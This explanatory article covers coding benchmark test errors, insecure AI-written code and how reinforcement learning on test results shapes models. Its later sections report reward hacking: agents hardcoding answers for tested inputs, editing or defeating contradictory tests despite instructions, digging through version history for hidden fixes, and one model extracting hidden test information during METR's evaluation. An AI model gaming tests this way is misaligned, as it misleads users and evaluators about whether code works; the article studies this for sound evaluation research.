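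The best models had reached 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests, good guesses and memorised solutions could each explain some of those passes.

Datacurve measured both kinds of error more directly in SWE-bench Pro and in its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations try each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

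VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro gave wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts reviewed, which matches the sum of the two rates. If both rates are shares of all attempts, the benchmark understated the models' success rate by about 15.5 points (24 − 8.5). Datacurve benefits from this comparison, and the judging model could be wrong. But OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-bench Pro, also found more flaws that make correct code fail than flaws that let wrong code pass.

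### Does insecure code count as wrong?

A program can also pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker read private data or run commands. "Capability Without Security", a July 2026 study, compared how often models write working code with how often that code is secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, carried out the study, and Checkmarx, which sells software security products, commissioned and funded it. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that the organisation kept full control over the design, analysis and conclusions, but Checkmarx has a commercial interest in evidence that AI-written code needs security review.

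The study tested two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code, while SusVibes involves adding features to real projects. The models wrote working code on 83% to 95% of the tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 24% to 36% of all their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw each task was designed to expose. Checkmarx gives the same range as a share of the working code, which would make the share of all answers about 20% to 34%.

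*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent academic study, found a similar gap. It tested coding agents on SusVibes, a new set of 186 tasks, and 79.3% of the solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. Claude 4 Sonnet, working through an agent called SWE-agent, solved only 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. This model is older than the four in Kabanov's study, but the tests did not come from a security company.

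In one SusVibes task, an agent works on GitPython, a library that runs the version-control program Git, and adds a method for copying a code repository. Some of Git's options can make it run other commands, so the method has to check the options it receives. A patch without that check could still copy every repository an ordinary user tries, but *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* explains that it fails the security tests.

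The size of the problem depends on the choice of tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from another security company, gives GPT-5.5 a security pass rate of 68% on its 80 tasks. The average across more than 100 models over four years is 56%, with no improvement. Kabanov also found that security lagged behind functionality. The earlier generation of models wrote working code on only 44% to 61% of tasks, and although that share has risen a lot since then, security hasn't improved by a similar amount.

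In Kabanov's study, a general instruction to follow good security practice helped only a little, adding 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in real projects. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the program, raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. These extra steps made the work four to five times as expensive, and about half the tasks still had no secure, working solution.

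In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan and then left it out of the code. Lagonsin reports that models could often identify the right defence when asked directly. This looks more like a failure to use knowledge than a lack of it, but several examples don't show how often each problem occurs.

Whether insecure code is incorrect depends on the specification. If the user asks for a program that shows an account's data only to its owner, a program that shows the data to someone else is incorrect, even if this happens only with an attacker's input that an ordinary user wouldn't think to try. A security test that tries such an input is therefore also a functional test.

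Correctness is harder to judge when the request doesn't mention security. A programmer might want a quick script for files on their own computer, where a defence against hostile input would add work without much benefit. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests enforced a requirement that the prompt omitted and that nobody could reasonably infer. By that standard, a test for an unstated security requirement can also be unfair.

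But many security requirements are reasonable to infer. Someone who asks for a login page on a public website shouldn't have to add that strangers must not be able to log in. A model can also infer requirements from existing code in the project that treats certain inputs as dangerous. When the model itself has written down the necessary defence, its absence from the prompt hardly justifies leaving it out of the code. It makes sense to count security as part of correctness when the request, the project or the program's obvious use requires it, and to report it separately when the requirement is unclear. The figure of 24% to 36% then measures how often models meet partly unstated requirements on tasks that researchers chose because mistakes were likely, so it doesn't show that two thirds of all AI-written code contains a security flaw.

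### How often the strongest models fail in late 2026

By November 2026, the strongest models still failed about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks on DeepSWE and well over half on some other benchmarks. The scores in the table come from LLM Reference's page of collected results, *DeepSWE 1.1*; TecAdmin's roundup of new releases, *November 2026 AI Models* (2026); Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026); and Arab48's Arabic news report, *رغم تقدمها* (2026).

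| Benchmark | Model | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta, the model's developer |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | Anthropic, the model's developer |
| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | Specific Labs |
| Alibaba-led benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | Researchers at Alibaba and Asian universities |

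The DeepSWE scores cover 113 long tasks. Many developers run the benchmark themselves, sometimes with different software around the model, so a difference of a few points between models means little. Datacurve tested GPT-6 Astra with the benchmark's standard set-up and averaged four runs. If Datacurve is right that its tests reject correct solutions only about 1% of the time, faulty tests explain very little of the model's 26% failure rate. However, the 1% figure comes from Datacurve's audit of 30 tasks in its own benchmark.

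Real-SWE uses private code from real companies, which makes it less likely that models saw the answers in training. It has only ten tasks, which include work on billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software, or 80 each if it divided them equally. In that case, a score of 38.8% means 31 successful attempts. Repeating the same ten tasks makes each model's result on them more reliable, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on other companies' code.

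The Alibaba-led benchmark is deliberately hard. Its researchers searched more than 26,000 real coding sessions for requests that had given users trouble, such as ones that users had to rephrase or whose results they had to undo. They chose 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden criteria, about 8.5 per task. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of a task's criteria, but it met all of them on only 26.4% of the tasks. It completed 41% of the tasks that asked for a local change based on material such as images or recordings, and 17.9% of those that required coordinated changes across a project.

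The scores of 69.9% and 26.4% differ because they count success differently. A user may be able to finish a program that meets seven of eight requirements, but an agent that hands it over as complete has still done the task wrong. Because the researchers selected requests that had already caused problems, 26.4% is probably well below the models' success rate in everyday use. To reduce false positives, they checked the programs in a browser, inspected the code and used a separate system to review positive results. Arab48 reports that this review was meant to exclude programs that only appeared to have the requested functions.

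Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small test in which VentureBeat put five kinds of fault into a real project of about 8,400 lines. Four models received the same error reports and had three attempts at each fault. All four models always fixed the simplest fault, whose symptom and cause were in the same part of the code. None of the four fixed a case in which two bugs hid each other's effects. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in nine. The test is weak evidence of which model is better, because each model had only 15 attempts and a limit of 70 tool calls per attempt. When VentureBeat raised the limit to 100, Opus 5.5 also succeeded 10 times.

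Readers of such scores need to know how often the tests are wrong. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no one should publish a leaderboard without a record of its audits. The record would list any hidden requirements that the tests assume, report checks for leaked answers, and include a second score on a cleaner set of tasks if one exists. The second score would show whether a model still leads once the known bad tasks are removed.

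## How does reinforcement learning on executed code teach correctness?

Tests are imperfect, but they can check millions of programs without anyone reading them, so developers use the results as rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. It can learn to write `max` in the `merge` function because it already does so sometimes, and those versions pass the tests and are rewarded.

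Models trained this way usually pass more tests on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether they also gain abilities they didn't have before.

### The training loop

One step of training goes like this:

1. The software draws a problem that comes with hidden tests and gives the model only the description.
2. The model writes a group of programs.
3. The software runs each program on the tests in a sandbox.
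4. It gives each program a reward based on the results.
5. It compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model's parameters.

In *CODERL+*, Jiang and colleagues trained on about 27,000 contest problems for up to 1,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 128 problems with eight answers to each, so a full run produced about a million answers.

The code that runs the tests can be short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of about twenty lines. It saves the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1 if all the tests pass, or 0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. According to the book, a real system also needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and isolation from the network.

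The reward R is usually all-or-nothing, 1 for a program that passes every hidden test and 0 for any other.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) defines the goal of training as maximizing the expected value of this reward. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, its expected value is the chance of getting a 1, so this means raising pass@1 on the training problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries earns an average reward of only 0.01 on it.

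### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A pass means little on a problem that the model always solves and a lot on one that it rarely solves. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) therefore compares each program with the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is the program's advantage. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

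Suppose the model writes eight versions of `merge` and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Every token in a program gets the same advantage. This seems crude, because the six failing versions may be right in all but one expression, and training pushes down their correct lines along with the faulty one. But the eight advantages add up to zero. If all eight programs are identical up to `merged[-1][1] =`, the pushes on that shared text almost cancel, and most of the update falls on the choice between `max` and `end`. (They don't cancel exactly, because GRPO averages over each program's length and the versions with `max` are slightly longer.)

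Real programs differ in many ways at once. If both passing versions happen to call the list `result`, training will reinforce that name too. Over many groups, such coincidences should average out, while versions that use `max` keep passing.

When a model reasons before writing the program, training assigns the reasoning the same advantage as the code. If attempts in which the model considered one booking falling inside another pass more often, training can make the model more likely to consider such cases, perhaps on other problems too.

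GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the program, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a set range. For example, if the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a token had a probability of 0.25, GRPO gives no extra reward for raising that probability above 0.30. A penalty can also keep the model close to an earlier version.

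### Why the difficulty of the problems matters

If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so software typically adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from either group, even though writing and running the eight programs took computation.

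| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model has to produce one first. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain both passes and failures. If it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 8% will, so most of the attempts are wasted.

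Developers choose problems near the limit of what the model can do. *CodeMidas* (2026), which generates training tasks for coding agents from existing code, keeps only tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The right set changes during training, because an improving model starts to pass every time on problems that used to be useful.

### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

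Partial credit lets the model learn from problems it never fully solves. Suppose a problem has ten tests, one of which has a short booking inside a long one. The faulty `merge` passes the other nine, so it gets 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.9 if the reward is the share of tests passed. The table shows a group with one correct program, five copies of the faulty `merge` and two programs that crash on every test.

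| Program | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Share-of-tests reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1 program) | 1 | +2.65 | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Faulty `merge` (5 programs) | 0 | −0.38 | 0.9 | +0.53 |
| Crashes (2 programs) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.73 |

With partial credit, the model mostly learns not to crash. The faulty function gets a positive advantage, and the gap between its advantage and the correct function's shrinks from 3.02 to 0.25. If the group contained no correct program, the model would learn nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, but partial credit would still reward the faulty function more than the programs that crash. That may help a weak model start learning, but it also reinforces a program with a bug.

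Partial credit makes no difference if every program in the group is either correct or the faulty `merge`. With two correct programs and six faulty ones, the rewards are 1 and 0.9, but dividing by the much smaller standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 again.

### CodeRL

Before GRPO existed, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce, 2022) trained a model on test results. Each program earned a reward of −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. *CodeRL* then subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the baseline crashed and another program ran but failed a test, that program scored −0.3 − (−0.6), or +0.3, so training reinforced it even though it was wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward instead.

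A second, smaller model, the critic, learned to predict which of the four results a program would get. Its predictions were used to weight each token separately, because one misplaced space can break an otherwise correct Python program. Removing the baseline hurt performance the most, and giving every token the same weight also did worse than using the critic.

The final model had 770 million parameters and solved 2.69% of the problems in the APPS benchmark at pass@1. GPT-J, which was almost eight times as large and had learned only from example solutions, solved 1.82%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Le and colleagues also changed the pretraining and used the critic to help the finished model revise its programs. Jiang and colleagues write that the gains in this early work were too modest to make reinforcement learning a compelling alternative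 to training on examples.

### Learning to use test results

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models at Meta to revise their programs after failed tests on hard contest problems. Each problem had public tests, whose results the model could see, and private tests, which decided its reward. If a program failed a public test, the software added the error to the conversation and asked for a new version. This continued until a program passed the public tests or the model had used its three attempts. The model then got +1 if everything passed and −1 if anything failed, with a penalty of 0.2 for any reply without valid code.

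A program must pass the private tests as well as the public ones, and the model isn't shown the private tests. If the public tests for `merge` contain only ordinary overlaps, the faulty version passes them, goes straight to the private tests and gets a reward of −1, and the model isn't told which test failed. Over many problems, programs that handle more than the visible examples earn higher rewards.

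The 70-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% after it. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 10.5% to 16.0%. The training mainly taught the smaller model to use feedback. When it made three independent attempts without seeing any results, its score fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. Under the same conditions, the larger model improved from 26.2% to 30.3%.

To check that the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with errors from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then became much worse at repairing their programs. Before training, the models often just repeated their previous program after a failure. Without such training, feedback doesn't help every model. GPT-4o did slightly better with three independent attempts (25.3%) than with three attempts and feedback (24.3%).

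### Reasoning models

The approach became much more prominent in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with published weights. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no example solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers DeepSeek-R1, reports that fixed rules set the rewards by checking the format and the answer, including by running code. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek left out a learned reward model because it found that such a model may lead to reward hacking in large training runs. R1 itself also learned from examples. Its last stage added rewards based on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, after training on checkable rewards had developed its reasoning.

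*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a rating of 2029 for the model on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, ahead of 96.3% of human competitors. DeepSeek-V3, a general model built on the same pretrained base, was rated 1134. R1 learned from examples of long reasoning as well as from rewards, so the 895-point difference can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, found that the company's models kept improving at programming contests as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning and let the models reason for longer. One of them, o1-ioi, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that both proprietary and open models have since reached gold-medal level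 in such contests. The pipeline it describes combines example solutions, rewards from running code and repeated revision of answers.

Contest problems suit this training well because they come with precise descriptions and thorough hidden tests. Most software work has neither, so developers have had to create both for coding agents.

### Training agents on whole projects

An agent's training tasks usually have the same form as those in SWE-bench Verified, with two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original project and pass after a correct change. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the change, so they catch an agent that breaks something else. For a room-booking site with the faulty `merge`, a fail-to-pass test might book a short meeting inside a long one, and a pass-to-pass test might check that cancelling a booking still works.

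*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set with 1,000 tasks of this kind, all newly written by experts. The task descriptions state the edge cases, exact interfaces and restrictions that the tests check, which avoids the unstated requirements that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. In another 700 tasks, the agent has to produce something in a command-line environment, and hidden checks inspect the environment's final state.

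Other developers build tasks automatically from changes that programmers have made to public projects. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this in 18 programming languages. The process deletes each project's version history so that an agent can't look up the original fix. It also uses several agent programs, because a model trained with only one becomes too dependent on that program's tools.

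All this is harder than collecting contest problems. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou considers the shortage of reproducible environments and checkable rewards a bigger obstacle than model size. Long tasks also make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. An agent may run a hundred commands before the tests produce a single 0 or 1, and GRPO would give every command the same advantage. The team instead uses PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point.

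### A reward for predicting what the code does

A reward of 0 shows that a program failed but not where it went wrong. Jiang and colleagues designed CODERL+ to get more information out of failed programs. During training, the model receives one of its own failed programs with an input and must give the final value of each variable. Its reward is the share of values it gets right.

For the faulty `merge` with the bookings [1,10] and [2,3], the final values are 2 for `start`, 3 for `end` and 1,3 for `merged`. A model that treats the function as correct would answer 1,10 for `merged` and get a reward of 2/3. To get the full reward, it has to work out what the buggy line does. The software already has the right values from running the program, so these exercises need no new data. They made up 40% of each batch after the first steps.

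Jiang and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of problems the model solved with one program and how often it correctly predicted a given program's output.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | Average of the three | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 88.4% | 50.6% | 34.3% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
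| GRPO | 87.2% | 60.0% | 35.4% | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| CODERL+ | 90.9% | 63.3% | 36.9% | 63.7% | 85.0% |

Ordinary GRPO helped much less consistently than its average gain suggests, because nearly all of that gain came from LeetCode. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8% and left that model's average unchanged. Two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, lowered the Qwen model's average to 54.3% and 56.2%, respectively. A reward for passing tests therefore doesn't guarantee better code, at least in small models with these settings. Adding the prediction exercises improved the averages in every case.

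The model improved far more at predicting output than at writing programs. The difference between GRPO and CODERL+ on HumanEval is six of the 164 problems, with one answer per problem, so chance could explain part of it. Still, there were gains on all three sets.

The researchers also used a probe, a simple statistical model that reads information from a model's internal activity, to estimate the value a variable would have when the program ran. The probe used the activity at the point where the model wrote the variable's name. Its estimates were more accurate for the CODERL+ model than for the other two at every layer, especially the middle ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the CODERL+ model takes more account of what code does while writing it. The result shows that the information is easier to find in that model, which isn't surprising since it was trained to predict variables,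 but not that the model uses the information to choose its next token.

### What laboratories disclose about current models

By late 2026, Reflection AI had spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for Beam, a model for coding and agent tasks, using about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The run produced more than 100 million attempts in nearly a million training environments, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). The company says scores were still rising when it stopped. But Beam scored 44.4% on DeepSWE, almost 30 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the size of the run isn't the only thing that affects performance.

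Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trains models that other companies have already put through extensive reinforcement learning. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that further training raised Kimi K2.7's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 72.7% to 81.5%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar run on the newer Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's score rose from 88.3% to 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 68.5% to 73.0% on DeepSWE. All of these figures are Cognition's own.

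OpenAI and Anthropic publish less that outsiders can compare. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 2025). The training aimed to make the model run tests repeatedly until they passed and match human style and programmers' preferences about proposed changes, so the model learned from more than whether its code worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 doesn't differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards.

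### Does the training add new ability?

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR, using pass@1 to measure reliability and pass@k at large k to measure how many problems a model can solve at all.

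Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at larger k. For example, a model might solve problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, then solve A 90% of the time and never solve B afterward. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the original model's average pass@k is higher from k=7 onward. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

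GRPO could plausibly cause this. With eight programs per group, only about 15% of the groups for problem B would contain a correct one, so training would seldom reinforce the approaches that solve it. Frequent updates from problem A could also make the model's attempts at B less varied.

Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, code and problems with images, trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with many. For code, they used LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks to test a seven-billion-parameter model before and after training on about 12,000 problems. They also tested the larger DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench. Each starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. Code gives a cleaner test of this than mathematics because a model can guess a numerical answer but is very unlikely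 to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The finding matters less to someone who uses the model's first answer than to a researcher. If training raises the chance that a model writes `max` from 50% to 95%, the model has gained no new ability in this sense, but it makes the mistake a tenth as often. There also seems to be plenty of room for such gains. In the team's experiments on mathematics, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256 with each of the six training methods.

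*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability can itself produce new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will get all 20 right about four times in 100,000. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is below 1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 12% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, which counts as new ability when measured by pass@k.

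The two positions are therefore compatible. Whether training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve probably depends on the problems used and how long training lasts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can widen that range. This would fit the GRPO calculation, since practice on easier problems can make the first success on a harder one more likely.

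Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models that wrote each answer in one go, and they suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might change the result. The experiments in *RLEF* allowed such interaction, and training still raised the larger model's score from 50.3% to 54.5% when it could write 100 programs and submit ten. The gain was much smaller than with three attempts, which Gehring and colleagues take as a sign that the trained model's programs had become less varied.

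Pan and colleagues see Cognition's results as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", because models that had already had extensive reinforcement learning kept improving. But scores like these measure how often a model succeeds, which would also rise if the model had only become more reliable, so they can't settle this dispute.

For code, RLVR may be no better than training on example solutions. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR did clearly better in mathematics but had no consistent advantage in programming. On HumanEval, the two methods were about equal at pass@1, and the models trained on examples pulled ahead as k increased. These models solved only about 41% to 54% of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt, far fewer than current coding models do, and the result may not hold for larger models.

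## What does a model learn when the tests that reward it are weak?

A model rewarded for passing tests learns to write code that passes them, which makes it a better programmer if the tests separate correct programs from wrong ones. When the tests are weak, the code it learns to write may have an ordinary bug that no test catches, or may recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

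### The chance that a passing program is correct

Suppose a model writes a correct program for a problem with probability p. Correct programs pass the tests at a rate a, which is below 1 if some tests are faulty. Wrong programs pass at a rate f, the false-positive rate. Of all the model's programs, a share p·a is correct and passes, while a share (1 − p)·f is wrong and passes. Dividing the correct passing programs by all the passing programs gives the chance that a program that passes is correct:

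P(correct | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

If 30% of a model's programs are correct (p = 0.3), and the tests pass every correct program (a = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), then the share of passing programs that are correct is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 0.81. If the tests pass 40% of wrong programs instead (f = 0.4), the share falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.28), or about 0.52, so nearly half of the passing programs are wrong. The table gives the share for other values, with a still at 1.

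| Share of programs that are correct (p) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 88% | 79% |
| 30% | 81% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 34% | 21% | 12% |

Weak tests do the most harm on hard problems. If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, tests that reject 90% of wrong programs still pass about two wrong programs for every correct one.

The formula also covers tests that reject correct code. If a equals f, the result is p, so passing the tests gives no evidence about whether a program is correct. If a is 0, every passing program is wrong.

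The false-positive rate depends on the model as well as the tests. The EvalPlus results on HumanEval give a rough estimate of it, assuming that every program that passed the added tests was correct. On that assumption, 23.8% of GPT-4's programs were wrong, and about half of those (12.2 points) had passed the original tests. The same calculation gives ChatGPT a false-positive rate of about 0.27. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but the original tests missed a larger share of them, presumably because they were subtler.

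### Why training raises the false-positive rate

With an all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is the share of programs that pass, p·a + (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of programs that are correct, a is the share of correct programs that pass, and f is the share of wrong programs that pass. With p at 0.3, a at 1 and f at 0.1, the average reward is 0.37. It would rise to 0.58 if the model learned to write correct programs 53% of the time and f stayed the same, or if p stayed at 0.3 and f rose to 0.4. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell these outcomes apart, although 92% of the passing programs are correct in the first case and 52% in the second.

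Training raises f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, because it rewards those programs as much as correct ones. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are correct, seven are wrong but pass, and 63 fail. If training makes each passing program three times as likely relative to the failing ones, the next 100 will include about 52 correct programs, 12 wrong ones that pass, and 36 that fail. The model now writes more correct programs, and 81% of its passing programs are still correct, but f has risen from 0.10 to 0.25 because training removes only the mistakes that the tests detect. If this continued until every program passed, about 19 in 100 would still be wrong.

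If a model never solves a problem correctly, any program it writes that passes the tests must be wrong. When such passes are rare, GRPO gives them the same large advantage it would give equally rare correct solutions.

The faulty `merge` function is an example of a mistake that survives. Suppose these are the hidden tests:

```python
assert merge([]) == []
assert merge([[1, 2], [3, 4]]) == [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
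assert merge([[1, 4], [2, 5]]) == [[1, 5]]
assert merge([[5, 8], [1, 6]]) == [[1, 8]]
```

None of the four tests has one interval inside another, so the faulty function and the corrected one both pass and get a reward of 1. In a group with two correct programs, four copies of the faulty one and two programs that crash, all six passing programs get an advantage of +0.58. A fifth test with the bookings [1,10] and [2,3] would lower the faulty function's advantage to −0.58 and raise the correct one's to +1.73. Without that test, the rewards don't favor `max` over `end`, however long training lasts.

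### Overfitting and test-specific code

The faulty `merge` is an honest attempt that overfits the tests. It uses a method that solves most of the problem and has a bug that the tests don't reveal. The following function also passes all four tests:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    if intervals == [[1, 4], [2, 5]]:
        return [[1, 5]]
    if intervals == [[5, 8], [1, 6]]:
        return [[1, 8]]
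    return intervals
```

This test-specific code merges nothing and gives the wrong answer for almost any other list with overlapping bookings. A user would notice that quickly, while the accidental bug in `merge` might go unnoticed for months. Another test with an ordinary overlap would catch the test-specific code but not the faulty `merge`.

A model can write test-specific code only if it has access to the expected answers. It may find them in a problem description's examples, in error messages from failed tests, or in test files that a coding agent can open. Keeping the tests hidden prevents most of this.

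Agents also look for complete solutions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new problems in an environment that contained no answers, but nearly every model looked for them. The models looked through the project's version history for the official fix, inspected the files where Git stores that history, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

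Gui argues that models learn this habit of searching for existing fixes from training environments that leak the answer. That is plausible, because a leak would reward searching most on problems the model can't otherwise solve, but the attempts to search don't by themselves show where the models learned to make them. A copied fix may be correct, but the harm comes when a model that has practised finding fixes instead of working them out has to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

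### Tests that contradict the specification

It is usually hard to tell from passing tests alone whether a program is correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that no program can satisfy both the tests and the written task. Every pass is therefore a false positive. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer. For `merge`, a test might say that [1,4] and [2,5] should give [1,6] instead of [1,5]. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the tests also contradict each other.

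Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original fix and on the unchanged project, and dropped any task where either version passed. Agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them not to edit the tests and to prioritize the specification. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

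GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, each time by violating the specification. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower ones than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs counted the calls to a function and changed the answer on the next call, so that one function could pass two contradictory tests. Others returned an object that compared as equal to anything. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tested input. For example, if a test wrongly requires 7 to be classified as not prime, the program checks for 7 and returns false.

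Repeated feedback made the problem slightly worse. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. Multiple submissions give an agent more chances to try something else after its honest attempts fail.

These rates measure what models do when an honest solution can't pass, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. The agents had instructions about whether to follow the written description or the test, and many disobeyed them. Without such instructions, a programmer who finds one odd expected value might assume that the description is out of date.

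### Eleven hours or 270

How evaluators treat such shortcuts can determine how capable a model appears. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some tasks, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

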